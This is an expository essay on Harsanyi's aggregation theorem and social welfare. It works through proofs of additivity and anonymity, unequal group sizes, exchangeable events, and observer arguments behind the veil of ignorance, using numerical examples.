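Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that the preferences of each individual and of society satisfy the expected utility axioms. Adding *Pareto indifference*, the first half of the Pareto principle, is then enough to make social utility a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people is easiest to follow with numbers. Ann and Bob both like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple has utility 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. W(apple, strawberry) is the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, with W(coconut, coconut) set at 0.

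Now compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each of them finds the two tosses equally good, so by Pareto indifference society does too. Since society's utility for a toss is the average over its two results, doubling both averages gives

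W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

This splits social utility into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. Ann finds an apple as good as a 0.6 chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, he is indifferent, so society must agree with Ann. It follows that W(apple, coconut) is 0.6 × W(banana, coconut). In the same way, W(coconut, strawberry) is 0.5 × W(coconut, banana). Writing a_1 for W(banana, coconut) and a_2 for W(coconut, banana), we get

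W(apple, strawberry) = 0.6a_1 + 0.5a_2.

In the general case, Pareto indifference implies that the social utility W of a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is the average of its values under the two, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture, and the same is true of W. The rule that computes W from the list must therefore take a weighted average of two lists to the same weighted average of their W values, and only weighted sums plus a constant do this.

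The fruit proof assumes that we can combine any fruit for Ann with any fruit for Bob. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption of this kind. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit in 1992. The theorem holds without it, but then the weights may not be unique.

Pareto indifference alone does not make the weights positive. For example, a society that ranks lotteries by Ann's utility minus Bob's satisfies it, because it is indifferent whenever they both are. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, states what follows from further conditions. If society finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. Under the full Pareto principle, all the weights are positive. If each person has a preference between some two lotteries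 that everyone else is indifferent between, society's ranking and everyone's utility functions together determine the weights up to a common multiple.

### How the assumptions compare

Harsanyi's assumptions give a more specific result, in which each term must be a multiple of expected utility. They exclude the planner who adds square roots, even though that planner's ranking is separable. This planner scores (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) at 1 each. A coin toss between them gives A and B a 50% chance each, and the planner scores the resulting (0.5, 0.5, 0) at about 1.41. But under expected utility theory, a toss between two equally good results can't be better than either of them.

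Debreu and Wakker's theorem allows this planner because it does not specify how the planner evaluates the lottery that a single type faces. It also allows someone to accept an additive form while rejecting the independence axiom for society, for example because tossing a coin can be fairer than favouring A. But it assumes separability directly, and it requires the Thomsen condition if there are only two types. Harsanyi's theorem implies separability and works for two people without the Thomsen condition.

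### Concern for relative position

The main objection to separability is that how well someone is doing may depend on how others are doing. A 40% chance of a decent income puts A ahead of C if C has no chance of one, but far behind if C is certain of one. A planner might reasonably weigh A's gains differently in these two cases, even though the planner's choice doesn't affect C's chance.

Harsanyi and Fleming both replied that people can be affected even when their own incomes stay the same. If relative income matters to A's well-being, an increase in C's income changes A's outcome, and A no longer faces the same lottery. Separability does not apply to such a case, so it can't be a counterexample.

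This reply conflicts with a condition of the theorem, which requires that any lottery for A can be combined with any lottery for B and C. If outcomes include relative position, some combinations are impossible, since A, B and C can't all be certain of an above-average income. The reply also doesn't address the objection of a planner who thinks inequality is bad even when it makes nobody's life worse. Harsanyi would reject that view because he wanted social judgments to leave no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state", but such a planner disputes that requirement.

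A planner can satisfy separability and still care about inequality. For example, the planner who adds square roots prefers equal chances to unequal ones with the same total. Under separability, C's position can't affect how A's gains trade off against B's. Fleming thought this was an advantage because it lets us ignore what we don't know about those we can't affect, such as Martians or people in the far future. Without separability, a planner choosing between two policies for A and B might first need to know how well off the Martians are.

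Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also credit Fleming with deriving separability from the Pareto principle and a dominance principle weaker than expected utility theory. The rank-weighted rule from the start shows how an argument of this kind can work. Consider two more coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.75, 1) |
| Second toss | (0.2, 0.75, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 1) |

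The rank-weighted planner prefers the first toss's result if the coin lands heads, by 1.2 to 1.15, and also if it lands tails, by 3.1 to 3.0. So it seems this planner should prefer the first toss. But in both tosses A's overall chance of a decent income is 0.3, B's is 0.575 and C's is 0.5. The planner would then prefer the first toss even though it gives no group a better chance.

The planner can still answer that more matters than each group's overall chance, because the tosses differ in which groups do well together. But the planner must then give up Pareto indifference as well as separability.

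## The proof that every type is evaluated alike

If a planner's ranking satisfies anonymity and has an additive representation V_1(p_1) + ... + V_n(p_n), then the terms V_1, ..., V_n must be the same function, apart from constants. This holds whether the representation comes from Debreu's theorem, Harsanyi's or elsewhere. The proof, which Wienand and colleagues give as a step in a longer argument, takes a few lines of algebra and compares a profile with the same profile after two types have swapped lotteries.

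### The swap argument

Pick any two types, s and t, and any two lotteries, p and r. Let s face p and t face r, and give the other types any lotteries at all. Now swap the lotteries of s and t and leave everyone else's alone. By anonymity the two profiles are equally good, so their totals are equal. The other types contribute the same amount to both totals, so their terms cancel, leaving

V_s(p) + V_t(r) = V_s(r) + V_t(p).

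Subtracting V_t(p) and V_t(r) from both sides gives

V_s(p) − V_t(p) = V_s(r) − V_t(r).

The left side is the gap between V_s and V_t at p, and the right side is the gap at r. Since p and r could be any two lotteries, the gap is the same at every lottery, so V_s is V_t plus a constant.

We can also write the equation as V_s(p) − V_s(r) = V_t(p) − V_t(r), so moving from r to p is worth exactly as much for type s as for type t.

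To get a single function for everyone, we use type 1 as the standard and write each V_s as V_1 plus a constant c_s. The total for a profile is then

V_1(p_1) + V_1(p_2) + ... + V_1(p_n) + (c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_n).

The bracket is the same for every profile, so dropping it never changes a comparison. If we now write H for V_1, the planner ranks profiles by

H(p_1) + H(p_2) + ... + H(p_n).

This H is the *common evaluation*. Wienand and colleagues then rescale the sum so that each type has weight 1/n, which doesn't affect the ranking either.

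An earlier version of Wienand and colleagues' proof concluded directly from the swap equation that V_s and V_t are equal. That does not follow, because the equation still holds if V_s exceeds V_t by a constant, such as 3, at every lottery. A later version adds the missing step. The error was harmless because the constants drop out.

The converse also holds. Suppose each V_s is H plus a constant c_s. Rearranging the lotteries in a profile changes only the order in which the n values of H are added, so the total stays the same and the two profiles are equally good. An additive ranking therefore satisfies anonymity exactly when any two of its terms differ by a constant. Since this argument works for every function H, anonymity alone does not restrict the shape of the common evaluation.

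### An example with three types

Let each type's lottery be a chance of a good outcome. In the profile (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), A has a chance of 0.5, B has 0.2 and C has 0.4. Swapping A's and B's chances gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.4). Three planners score the two profiles as follows:

| Terms for A, B and C | Score of (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | Score of (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| p, p² and p | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| p, p + 3 and p | 4.1 | 4.1 |
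| p, 2p and p | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The first planner violates anonymity. For A, moving from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth 0.3, but for B it is worth only 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. The difference of 0.09 equals the difference between the two scores.

The second planner ranks profiles exactly as someone who only adds up the chances would, even though giving B a bonus of 3 seems to favour B.

The third planner fails in the opposite direction from the first, by counting B's gains double. All three planners agree that a higher chance is better for each type, but anonymity also requires a gain of a given kind to count equally whoever receives it.

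A planner can pass one swap and still violate the axiom. The first planner scores (0.3, 0.7, 0.4) at 0.3 + 0.49 + 0.4 = 1.19 and (0.7, 0.3, 0.4) at 0.7 + 0.09 + 0.4 = 1.19, because p − p² takes the same value at 0.3 and 0.7. The proof needs the swap to make no difference for every pair of lotteries, so a single failure refutes anonymity.

### What uniqueness adds

Wienand and colleagues cite Debreu's uniqueness result in this part of their proof, but the swap argument works without it because we started with an arbitrary additive representation and showed that its terms differ only by constants.

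Uniqueness is a separate matter. It means that no other additive representation of the same ranking has an essentially different H. Uniqueness could fail if each type had only a few possible lotteries. Suppose A, B and C can each face only a bad, a middling or a good lottery. A planner prefers whichever profile has more good lotteries and, if there is a tie, whichever has more middling ones. Values of 0, 1 and 4 for the three lotteries represent this ranking, but so do 0, 1 and any other value above 3.

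All these representations treat the types alike, as the swap argument requires. But they differ in how much better they rate good than middling, and the planner's ranking doesn't determine which is right. With values of 0, 1 and 4, the step from middling to good is worth three times the step from bad to middling, and with 0, 1 and 5 it is worth four times that step.

Under the conditions of Debreu and Wakker's theorem, any other common evaluation must have the form αH + β for some positive α. The common evaluation is therefore unique up to its units and starting point.

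### Which assumption does which work

The theorem has more assumptions than the swap argument uses. The table separates them:

| Assumption | Its role | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking has an additive representation | The other types' terms cancel | The planner treats types alike, but not through a sum |
| Swapping lotteries makes no difference | The two totals are equal | Each type can have a different term |
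| Every type can face every lottery | We can compare two terms at every lottery | Terms agree only at lotteries that both types can face |
| The permitted rearrangements link all the types | One function serves for everyone | Each linked block of types has its own function |
| The additive representation is unique | There is essentially one H | Several different H may represent the same ranking |
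| Continuity, and at least three types that matter | An additive representation exists | The swap argument still works for any ranking that has one |

The planner who gave weights of 3, 2 and 1 to the lowest, middle and highest chances satisfies anonymity but not additivity, so the planner's welfare function has no separate term for A that we could compare with B's.

The swap argument uses neither continuity nor expected utility. We only added values, subtracted them and checked whether they were equal, so the values don't have to be ordinary numbers. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, uses this to do without continuity. Pivato considers infinitely many people and compares only alternatives that differ for finitely many of them. In this setting, a ranking satisfies separability and anonymity for finite rearrangements if and only if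 it has an additive representation with one function u for everyone. Restricting anonymity to finite rearrangements avoids the conflict with the Pareto principle that arises when everyone in an infinite population shifts one place.

The values of u belong to a linearly ordered abelian group, a system in which we can add, subtract and compare. The real numbers are one such system, and some of the others can represent leximin. Pivato does this by making each value a list with one entry for each level of well-being. A life at level x has −1 in the entry for x and 0 everywhere else, so adding the values counts how many people are at each level. To compare two totals, we find the lowest level at which the counts differ and prefer the total with fewer people there. This rule is leximin, so leximin can be written as a sum with the same function for every person, although no sum of real numbers can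 represent it.

By the uniqueness part of Pivato's theorem, any other function that represents the same ranking can be obtained from u by applying a map that preserves order and addition and then adding a constant. For real numbers and a continuous ranking, this map is multiplication by a positive α.

### When types cannot face the same lotteries

The swap equation relates V_s and V_t only at lotteries that both types can face. In the earlier case, A's chance ranges from 0.4 to 1 and B's from 0 to 0.6. Swaps force the two terms to differ by a constant where these ranges overlap, from 0.4 to 0.6, but do not restrict A's term above 0.6 or B's term below 0.4.

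The planner who counted A's gains beyond 0.6 twice used V_B(p) = p for B. For A, the planner used V_A(p) = p up to 0.6 and V_A(p) = 2p − 0.6 above it. This planner scores (0.9, 0.2) at 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 and (0.6, 0.6) at 1.2, although the second profile has the higher sum of chances.

This planner may not favour A, however. Perhaps the planner counts gains above 0.6 double for anyone, and B never gets above 0.6. We can define a single function H that equals p up to 0.6 and 2p − 0.6 above it. Each type's term is then H over the range that type can reach. The planner's ranking is the same on either interpretation.

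The same trick works even if the two ranges do not overlap. If A's chance is always above 0.6 and B's is always below 0.4, a planner who gives A's chance double weight can define H(p) as 2p above 0.6 and p below 0.4. H is technically a common evaluation, but it does not guarantee equal treatment. The theorem has ethical force only if the types can trade places over a wide range of lotteries.

With restricted ranges, it may also not be enough to check swaps of two types. Suppose A can face only the bad or the middling lottery, B only the middling or the good one, and C only the bad or the good one. Any two types share a single lottery, so no two of them can trade different ones. But all three can move at once. The profile (bad, middling, good) becomes (middling, good, bad), and each type still faces a lottery that is possible for it. Anonymity makes these two profiles equally good, so

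V_C(good) − V_C(bad) = [V_A(middling) − V_A(bad)] + [V_B(good) − V_B(middling)].

C's rise from bad to good must therefore be worth as much as A's rise from bad to middling plus B's rise from middling to good. When every type can face every lottery, swaps alone are enough to prove this.

So far, each type has had its own range, whatever the other types faced. The problem is worse when what one type faces limits what another can face. Suppose the planner with weights of 3, 2 and 1 compares only profiles in which A has the lowest chance, B the middle one and C the highest. This planner ranks them by 3p_A + 2p_B + p_C. The weights are unequal, but the ranking never violates anonymity, because any rearrangement that changed the profile would also put the chances in the wrong order.

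In *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, Wakker (1993) studies such restricted sets, which arise when economists generalise the Gini index of inequality. On some restricted sets, a ranking can be complete, transitive, continuous and separable without having an additive representation. In one of Wakker's examples, the situations of three types are numbers, and the possible profiles form two regions joined through a common block. The planner ranks profiles by the sum of the three numbers, except that in one region only half of any excess over 9 counts. The profile (−1, 8, 8) lies in that region and sums to 15, so its adjusted total is 9 + 3 = 12. The profile (16, −2, −2) lies in the other region and sums to 12, so the two profiles are equally good.

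The planner's ranking agrees with the plain sum on the common block combined with either region. An additive representation of the whole ranking would have to match the plain sum in both regions, and on the same scale because they share the block. It would then rank 15 above 12, but the planner is indifferent between them. Separability doesn't rule this planner out, because the profiles above 9 in one region share no coordinate with those above 9 in the other.

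Each profile in this example has a neighbourhood in which some sum represents the ranking. Wakker found several published arguments that were wrong because they assumed such local sums always combine into a global one. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993) show in *From local to global additive representation* that they do under additional connectedness conditions. A planner with a restricted set of profiles therefore has to show that an additive representation exists before using the swap argument.

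### Swaps within blocks

A planner may also reject some swaps on moral grounds. Suppose outcomes are incomes, and types A and B have a disability that is expensive to live with, while types C and D do not. The planner sees no difference between A and B or between C and D, but thinks it matters whether a good chance goes to someone with the disability.

If we apply the swap argument within each pair, V_A and V_B must be the same function up to a constant, and so must V_C and V_D. The planner then ranks profiles by

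H_1(p_A) + H_1(p_B) + H_2(p_C) + H_2(p_D).

No permitted swap exchanges chances between a person evaluated by H_1 and a person evaluated by H_2. For example, suppose H_1(p) = 2p applies to A and B, and H_2(p) = p applies to C and D. The profile (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) then scores 1.8 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.4. Swapping A's and B's chances leaves the score at 3.4, but swapping A's and D's gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), which scores 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.6.

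Someone who objects to anonymity because of the disability case can still keep it among people who are alike in the relevant respect, with one evaluation per block. But they then need another argument for how to weigh a gain in one block against a gain in the other, since anonymity within blocks would also allow H_1 to be 100p or √p. If every type is its own block, the axiom has no effect.

### One cycle is enough

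The planner need not accept every permutation within a block from the start. Suppose A, B and C can all face the same lotteries, and the planner accepts only the rearrangement that moves B's lottery to A, C's to B and A's to C. Then the total before the move must equal the total after it for every profile.

Now change the lottery that A faces before the move from r to p. This changes the total before the move by V_A(p) − V_A(r). After the move, C faces that lottery, so the total changes by V_C(p) − V_C(r). The two totals were equal before the change and are still equal after it, so

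V_A(p) − V_A(r) = V_C(p) − V_C(r).

V_A and V_C therefore differ by a constant. Changing B's lottery shows that V_B and V_A also differ by a constant, because the cycle moves B's lottery to A. All three terms are then the same function up to constants, so by the converse, a planner with an additive ranking who is indifferent to the cycle must also be indifferent to all the other permutations, including swaps.

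The planner with terms p, p² and p fails this test too. The cycle turns (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) into (0.2, 0.4, 0.5), and the score falls from 0.94 to 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.86.

The same reasoning works for any number of types. Whenever a permitted permutation moves one type's lottery to another type, the terms of those two types differ by a constant. A set of permutations is therefore sufficient if a series of such moves links every type to every other. One cycle through all n types is sufficient, and so are the n − 1 swaps of neighbours (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on).

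Without additivity, linking the types in this way is much weaker than full anonymity. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) call a voting rule equitable if, for any two voters, some permutation of the voters moves the first to the second without ever changing an election's result. One of their examples has nine voters in three counties. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the three representatives then decide by majority. Voters in the same county can trade places without affecting the result, and so can whole counties, so the rule is equitable.

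Deciding a vote by the majority of counties isn't anonymous. Suppose there are three counties of three voters each, and voters 1 to 5 vote yes while voters 6 to 9 vote no. The first county (voters 1 to 3) and the second (4 to 6) both have a majority for yes, so the proposal passes. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, the second county changes to no and the third (7 to 9) stays at no, so the proposal fails, although there are still five votes for yes.

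Equitable rules can differ greatly from majority rule. Bartholdi and colleagues describe one in which every voter sits on a "row" committee and a "column" committee. If all the members of any row committee and any column committee vote the same way, they decide the election. With 10,000 voters and committees of 100, 199 people can decide the result. Such rules can treat linked voters differently after a swap because a voter's contribution isn't a separate term in a sum. In the county example, whether voter 5's vote makes a difference depends on how voters 4 and 6 vote.

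## Equal type probabilities and the weights

We did not need the type probabilities q_1, ..., q_n for the swap argument. To see what they add, write each term of the sum as a weight times an evaluation:

V_s(p) = q_s G_s(p).

G_s(p) measures how good it is to face the lottery p as a member of type s. The total is then an expected value for an observer who might turn out to be anyone.

A ranking of profiles determines the terms V_s, up to a common multiple and constants, but not how each term divides into q_s and G_s. The planner who doubles A's chance of a decent income and adds B's and C's as they are has the terms 2p, p and p. At least two attitudes could lie behind them:

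| Attitude | Weights | Evaluations for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A is twice as large as B or C, and everyone counts alike | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 4p, 4p, 4p |
| The groups are equally large, and members of A count double | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6p, 3p, 3p |

One of these planners is impartial between people and the other favours members of A, but they rank all profiles the same way. More generally, we can pick any positive weights q_s that add up to one, define G_s as V_s divided by q_s, and get the same ranking.

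### What anonymity and equal probabilities each contribute

Under anonymity, moving from a lottery r to a lottery p is worth the same for any two types s and t, so

q_s[G_s(p) − G_s(r)] = q_t[G_t(p) − G_t(r)].

If q_s and q_t are equal, they cancel, and G_s and G_t differ only by a constant. Equal probabilities therefore imply a common evaluation. Conversely, suppose G_s and G_t are the same function G, and choose p and r so that G(p) and G(r) differ. Dividing both sides by G(p) − G(r) gives q_s = q_t. This holds for every pair of types, and the probabilities sum to one, so each probability is 1/n.

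Anonymity alone does not establish that the probabilities are equal or that the evaluations are. An observer might give A a probability of 1/2 and B and C a probability of 1/4 each, but think a decent income is only half as valuable to A as to B or C. If the evaluations are 2p, 4p and 4p, each multiplied by its probability equals p. This observer satisfies anonymity and ranks every profile the same way as one who thinks the types are equally likely and values their incomes equally.

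Wienand and colleagues start from types of equal size, so they know that q_s = 1/n. If V is the term that all types share, the total is

V(p_1) + ... + V(p_n) = (1/n) × nV(p_1) + ... + (1/n) × nV(p_n).

Defining H as nV turns the sum into q_1H(p_1) + ... + q_nH(p_n). For the planner who adds up three chances, H(p) is 3p, and (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) scores (2.7 + 1.5 + 0.3)/3 = 1.5, as before. We could also keep H = V and divide the total by n. The published proof includes both steps, which leaves an extra factor of 1/n that doesn't affect the ranking.

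When the weights add up to one, a society in which every type faces the same lottery p scores exactly H(p). This is only a convenient normalization. The weights are 1/n because the types are equally large and we chose H to fit.

### Groups of different sizes

A planner who compares groups can find each group's share of the population by counting people, and the shares will often be unequal. Suppose that 20 of 100 people have rich parents and 80 have poor parents. The rich-born have a 0.9 chance of a good outcome and the poor-born have a 0.4 chance. On average, 18 of the rich-born and 32 of the poor-born have a good outcome, for a total of 50.

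Swapping the two lotteries raises the average number of people who do well to 80 (8 rich-born and 72 poor-born). If anonymity applied to these two types, the two societies would be equally good, even though 30 more people do well on average in the second.

Although the rich-born lose by the swap, the Pareto principle and anonymity between individuals together imply that it makes society better. To see this, we can treat each of the 100 people as a type of their own, facing the lottery of their group. In the original society, 20 people have a chance of 0.9 and 80 have a chance of 0.4. After the swap, 80 people have 0.9 and 20 have 0.4. Anonymity between individuals lets us rearrange the swapped society so that the rich-born are among those with 0.9. Then 60 of the poor-born have risen from 0.4 to 0.9 and nobody has lost anything, which is better by the Pareto principle. A planner who accepts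 both principles therefore has to reject anonymity between these two groups.

When each group is weighted by its share, swapping the two groups' chances raises the total for any common evaluation H that ranks a higher chance as better. The total goes from 0.2H(0.9) + 0.8H(0.4) to 0.2H(0.4) + 0.8H(0.9), a gain of 0.6[H(0.9) − H(0.4)].

If the two groups instead get equal weights, a rise of 0.1 in the rich-born group's chance of a good outcome counts as much as the same rise for the poor-born, although it gives a good outcome to only two more people on average, compared with eight among the poor-born. Each rich-born person in effect counts four times as much as each poor-born person.

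Equal weights also make the ranking depend on how people are divided into groups. Suppose the planner adds up the groups' chances and compares (0.9, 0.4) with (0.7, 0.5). The sums are 1.3 and 1.2, so the planner prefers (0.9, 0.4). If a statistician now divides the poor-born into four groups of 20 by region, with the same chances in every region, the sums become 0.9 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5 and 0.7 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.7. The planner now prefers (0.7, 0.5), although nobody's chances have changed under either option.

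### Splitting groups into equal parts

The regional example also points to a remedy. After the split there are five groups of 20, and anonymity is reasonable among them. The planner can apply the theorem to these five groups and score the original society at

(1/5)[H(0.9) + H(0.4) + H(0.4) + H(0.4) + H(0.4)] = 0.2H(0.9) + 0.8H(0.4).

Wienand and colleagues generalize this with three further axioms. Axiom 6, consistency, requires their ranking of societies with different group sizes to agree with their earlier ranking for equal groups whenever the two societies compared have the same equally large types. Under Axiom 7, Dalton's principle of populations, copying the whole population any number of times leaves a society exactly as good. Axiom 8 is the assumption about splitting, which also works in reverse. If two types with 50% and 30% of the population face the same lottery, the planner may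 merge them into one type with 80%.

Now let the shares be any positive fractions with a common denominator K, so that q_s = k_s/K. With shares of 0.35 and 0.65, for instance, K can be 20, and the numerators are 7 and 13. The proof copies the population K times so that every type divides evenly, then splits type s into k_s parts. Each part contains 1/K of the population and faces the lottery p_s. The theorem for equal types gives each part a weight of 1/K. Adding the parts of each type back together gives type s a weight of k_s/K, so the society scores

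q_1H(p_1) + ... + q_nH(p_n).

This is their Theorem 3, apart from an increasing transformation of the total that does not affect the ranking.

Ratios of whole numbers can approximate any other share, such as 1/√2, as closely as we like, so continuity extends the formula to all shares. Types with a share of zero drop out of the formula. In a finite population every share is already a ratio of whole numbers, so the continuity step matters only if q_s is a probability or an idealised proportion.

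A type's weight must be proportional to its share, because splitting a type into smaller ones that face the same lottery must not change the total weight. Suppose the weight is a function w of the share. An 80% type must count as much as four 20% types that face the same lottery, so w(0.8) must equal 4w(0.2). Squaring the share breaks this rule, because 0.8² is 0.64 while 4 × 0.2² is 0.16.

We copy societies for a separate reason, to show that a single H works for societies of every size. We cannot divide three people into five equal groups, or five people into three. But five copies of a three-person society and three copies of a five-person society both contain 15 people, so the planner can treat each person as a type and apply the theorem to both societies at once.

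Of the three axioms, a utilitarian is most likely to reject the principle of populations. Someone who thinks that doubling the number of happy people makes a world better will not accept that copying a population makes no difference. This dispute does not affect comparisons between societies with the same number of people.

Allowing group sizes to vary also lets us tell apart the two planners who doubled A's chance. If swapping the two groups' lotteries would still matter after A shrank to B's size, the planner favours members of A. If not, A counted double only because it had twice as many members.

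Other recent work still gives groups equal weight. *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others* (Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine, 2024) gives inequalities between groups priority over inequalities within them. According to Wienand and colleagues, it assumes that all groups are the same size, while a 2026 paper by Andreoli and colleagues on allocations of opportunities values each type by its expected utility and in effect weights all types equally. Equal weighting is harmless when the types are fifths of the population by parental income. For types based on ethnicity or region, it brings back the problem of the 20 and the 80, unless one first splits the groups into equal parts or believes that groups matter in their own right, regardless of their size.

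### Exchangeable events

Decision theorists use a similar idea to work out how likely someone thinks an event is. *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability* (Chew, Sagi and Wang, 2021) calls two events that cannot both happen *exchangeable* if a person is always indifferent to swapping their prizes, whatever the prizes for other events. Someone who doesn't mind whether they win $10 on red or on black, and wouldn't mind swapping any other prizes between the two, presumably thinks red and black are equally likely.

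If we replace the events with "turning out to be type 1", "turning out to be type 2" and so on, and the prizes with conditional lotteries, anonymity becomes the assumption that all n types are exchangeable. Exactly one of these events will occur, so each has probability 1/n.

This inference has the same gap as before. Consider a farmer who thinks a drought is half as likely as a normal year but expects money to be twice as useful in a drought. A drought has probability 1/3 and a dollar is worth 2 in it, while a normal year has probability 2/3 and a dollar is worth 1, so the products are equal. The farmer is indifferent to swapping the prizes between the two events, and an onlooker might wrongly conclude that the farmer thinks them equally likely. Chew and colleagues note in a footnote that such a sum can be rewritten with other probabilities if utility may depend on which event occurs. They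 define a person's subjective probability as the only one that matches the person's judgments of exchangeability. That definition settles how to use the term, but it doesn't show what the farmer believes.

Exchangeability can also yield unequal probabilities. One of their examples is an urn with purple, red, orange and teal balls. A person treats "purple or red" as exchangeable with orange, "purple or orange" with teal, and "purple or teal" with "red or orange". Writing the probabilities as P, R, O and T, we have

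P + R = O, P + O = T, P + T = R + O.

Solving these gives R = 2P, O = 3P and T = 4P, so the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. No two colours are exchangeable, but some combinations of colours are, which is enough to determine the probabilities. Similarly, the rich-born and the poor-born are not exchangeable as groups, but the 20 rich-born are exchangeable with any 20 of the poor-born, so the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

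Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem shows that judgments of exchangeability are not always consistent with each other. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 balls in unknown proportions of red and black. People typically don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, so they seem to give each colour a probability of 0.5 in both. Yet they prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know.

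No single assignment of probabilities accounts for this. Suppose we draw a ball from each urn, and write rb for red from the known urn and black from the unknown one. If red and black are equally likely in each urn, then

P(rr) + P(rb) = P(br) + P(bb), P(rr) + P(br) = P(rb) + P(bb).

Adding the equations gives P(rr) = P(bb). A bet on red from the known urn wins on rr and rb, and a bet on black from the unknown urn wins on rb and bb. The bets differ only in whether rr or bb wins, so someone who relied on these probabilities would be indifferent between them.

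An observer behind a veil of ignorance may be more like someone facing the unknown urn, because having no reason to expect to be Ann rather than Bob is not obviously the same as knowing the chances are equal.

### Are the chances behind the veil equal?

Vickrey gave no reason for assuming equal chances. Harsanyi gave one in a few lines of his 1953 paper, and Mongin divides this reason into two steps. First, an impartial observer has to judge as if completely ignorant of their own position. Second, being completely ignorant means having the same chance of every position. Mongin finds neither step compelling and thinks the second is especially weak. It relies on the "principle of insufficient reason", which Laplace applied to cases like this. Under this principle, possibilities are equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them.

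The probabilities an ignorant observer assigns depend on how we list the possibilities. An observer who considers only whether they will have rich or poor parents assigns 0.5 to each. If 20 of 100 people have rich parents, an observer who considers which person they will be assigns 0.2 to rich parents and 0.8 to poor ones. Harsanyi can reply that people are the right units. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about who should count and does not follow from ignorance.

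Rawls concluded that people behind the veil should not use probabilities, and objected that the assumption of equal chances was "not founded upon known features of one's society". Mongin keeps the probabilities but lets each observer have their own. To find an observer's probabilities, we need both their preferences between gambles with stated chances of being each person and their preferences between societies with no stated chances.

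Suppose an observer has an even chance of being Ann or Bob, and considers a 0.1 increase in Ann's chance of a decent income as good as a 0.1 increase in Bob's. The observer then values a decent income equally in both lives. But when nobody states the chances of being Ann or Bob, the same observer considers a 0.1 increase for Ann as good as a 0.2 increase for Bob. One of Mongin's axioms requires the observer to rank Ann's lotteries the same way in both cases, and Bob's too. If the utilities are also the same in both cases, the difference must come from the observer's own probabilities, which are 2/3 for being Ann and 1/3 for being Bob.

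This solves the identification problem for the observer, because the stated chances give an independent measure of the evaluations. But the weights will typically be unequal, a conclusion that Mongin admits may seem "surprising or even unpalatable". Mongin accepts equal treatment as an ethical ideal, but objects that anyone who uses it to justify equal chances has already assumed the equal weights, so the veil adds little.

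That seems right, but a hunch about who one would turn out to be is a poor reason to count Ann's gains double, and few people would call the result impartial. A planner who agrees can openly adopt anonymity as an ethical axiom, without using the veil. Similarly, Edi Karni's 1998 version of the observer argument includes a special axiom to make the observer's subjective probabilities equal.

Subjective probabilities also vary between observers, so there may be no single social ranking. Prasanta Pattanaik had reached a similar conclusion in 1968 from differences in people's attitudes to risk. He suggested treating the observers' moral rankings as individual preferences and combining them with Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Mongin doubts that the Pareto principle applies to moral judgments in this way, and points out that the theorem fails when the observers' probabilities differ.

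Mongin also sketches an approach that uses observed frequencies. An observer who knows what causes people's preferences might also know how common each cause is, and use those frequencies as the chances. Mongin expects this to produce unequal weights as well. But if 20 out of 100 people share the same background and tastes, that combination has a frequency of 0.2, which is 0.01 for each person. On this reading, frequencies support Harsanyi's equal chances for individuals and unequal weights only for groups.

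### Ignorance without a single probability

Gajdos and Kandil (2008), in *The ignorant observer*, represent complete ignorance by the set of all possible probability distributions over identities. To replace this set with equal chances, they argue, is to be neutral towards uncertainty, and rationality does not require that. Their observer may dislike uncertainty, as people do who avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn. Under their most restrictive assumptions, the observer ranks societies by

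θ × (lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (average utility),

where each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst prospect to 1 for the best. The number θ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the observer's aversion to uncertainty. If θ is 0, this is Harsanyi's average, and if θ is 1, it is Rawls's maximin.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose θ is 1/2 and three people have utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The observer takes every distribution over the three identities and moves it halfway towards equal chances, so each person has a probability of at least 1/6. The observer then judges the society by the distribution with the lowest expected utility, which gives the worst-off person a probability of 2/3. Its expected utility is 0.9/6 + 0.5/6 + 2 × 0.1/3 = 0.3. The formula also gives 0.3, as half the lowest utility (0.1) plus half the average (0.5).

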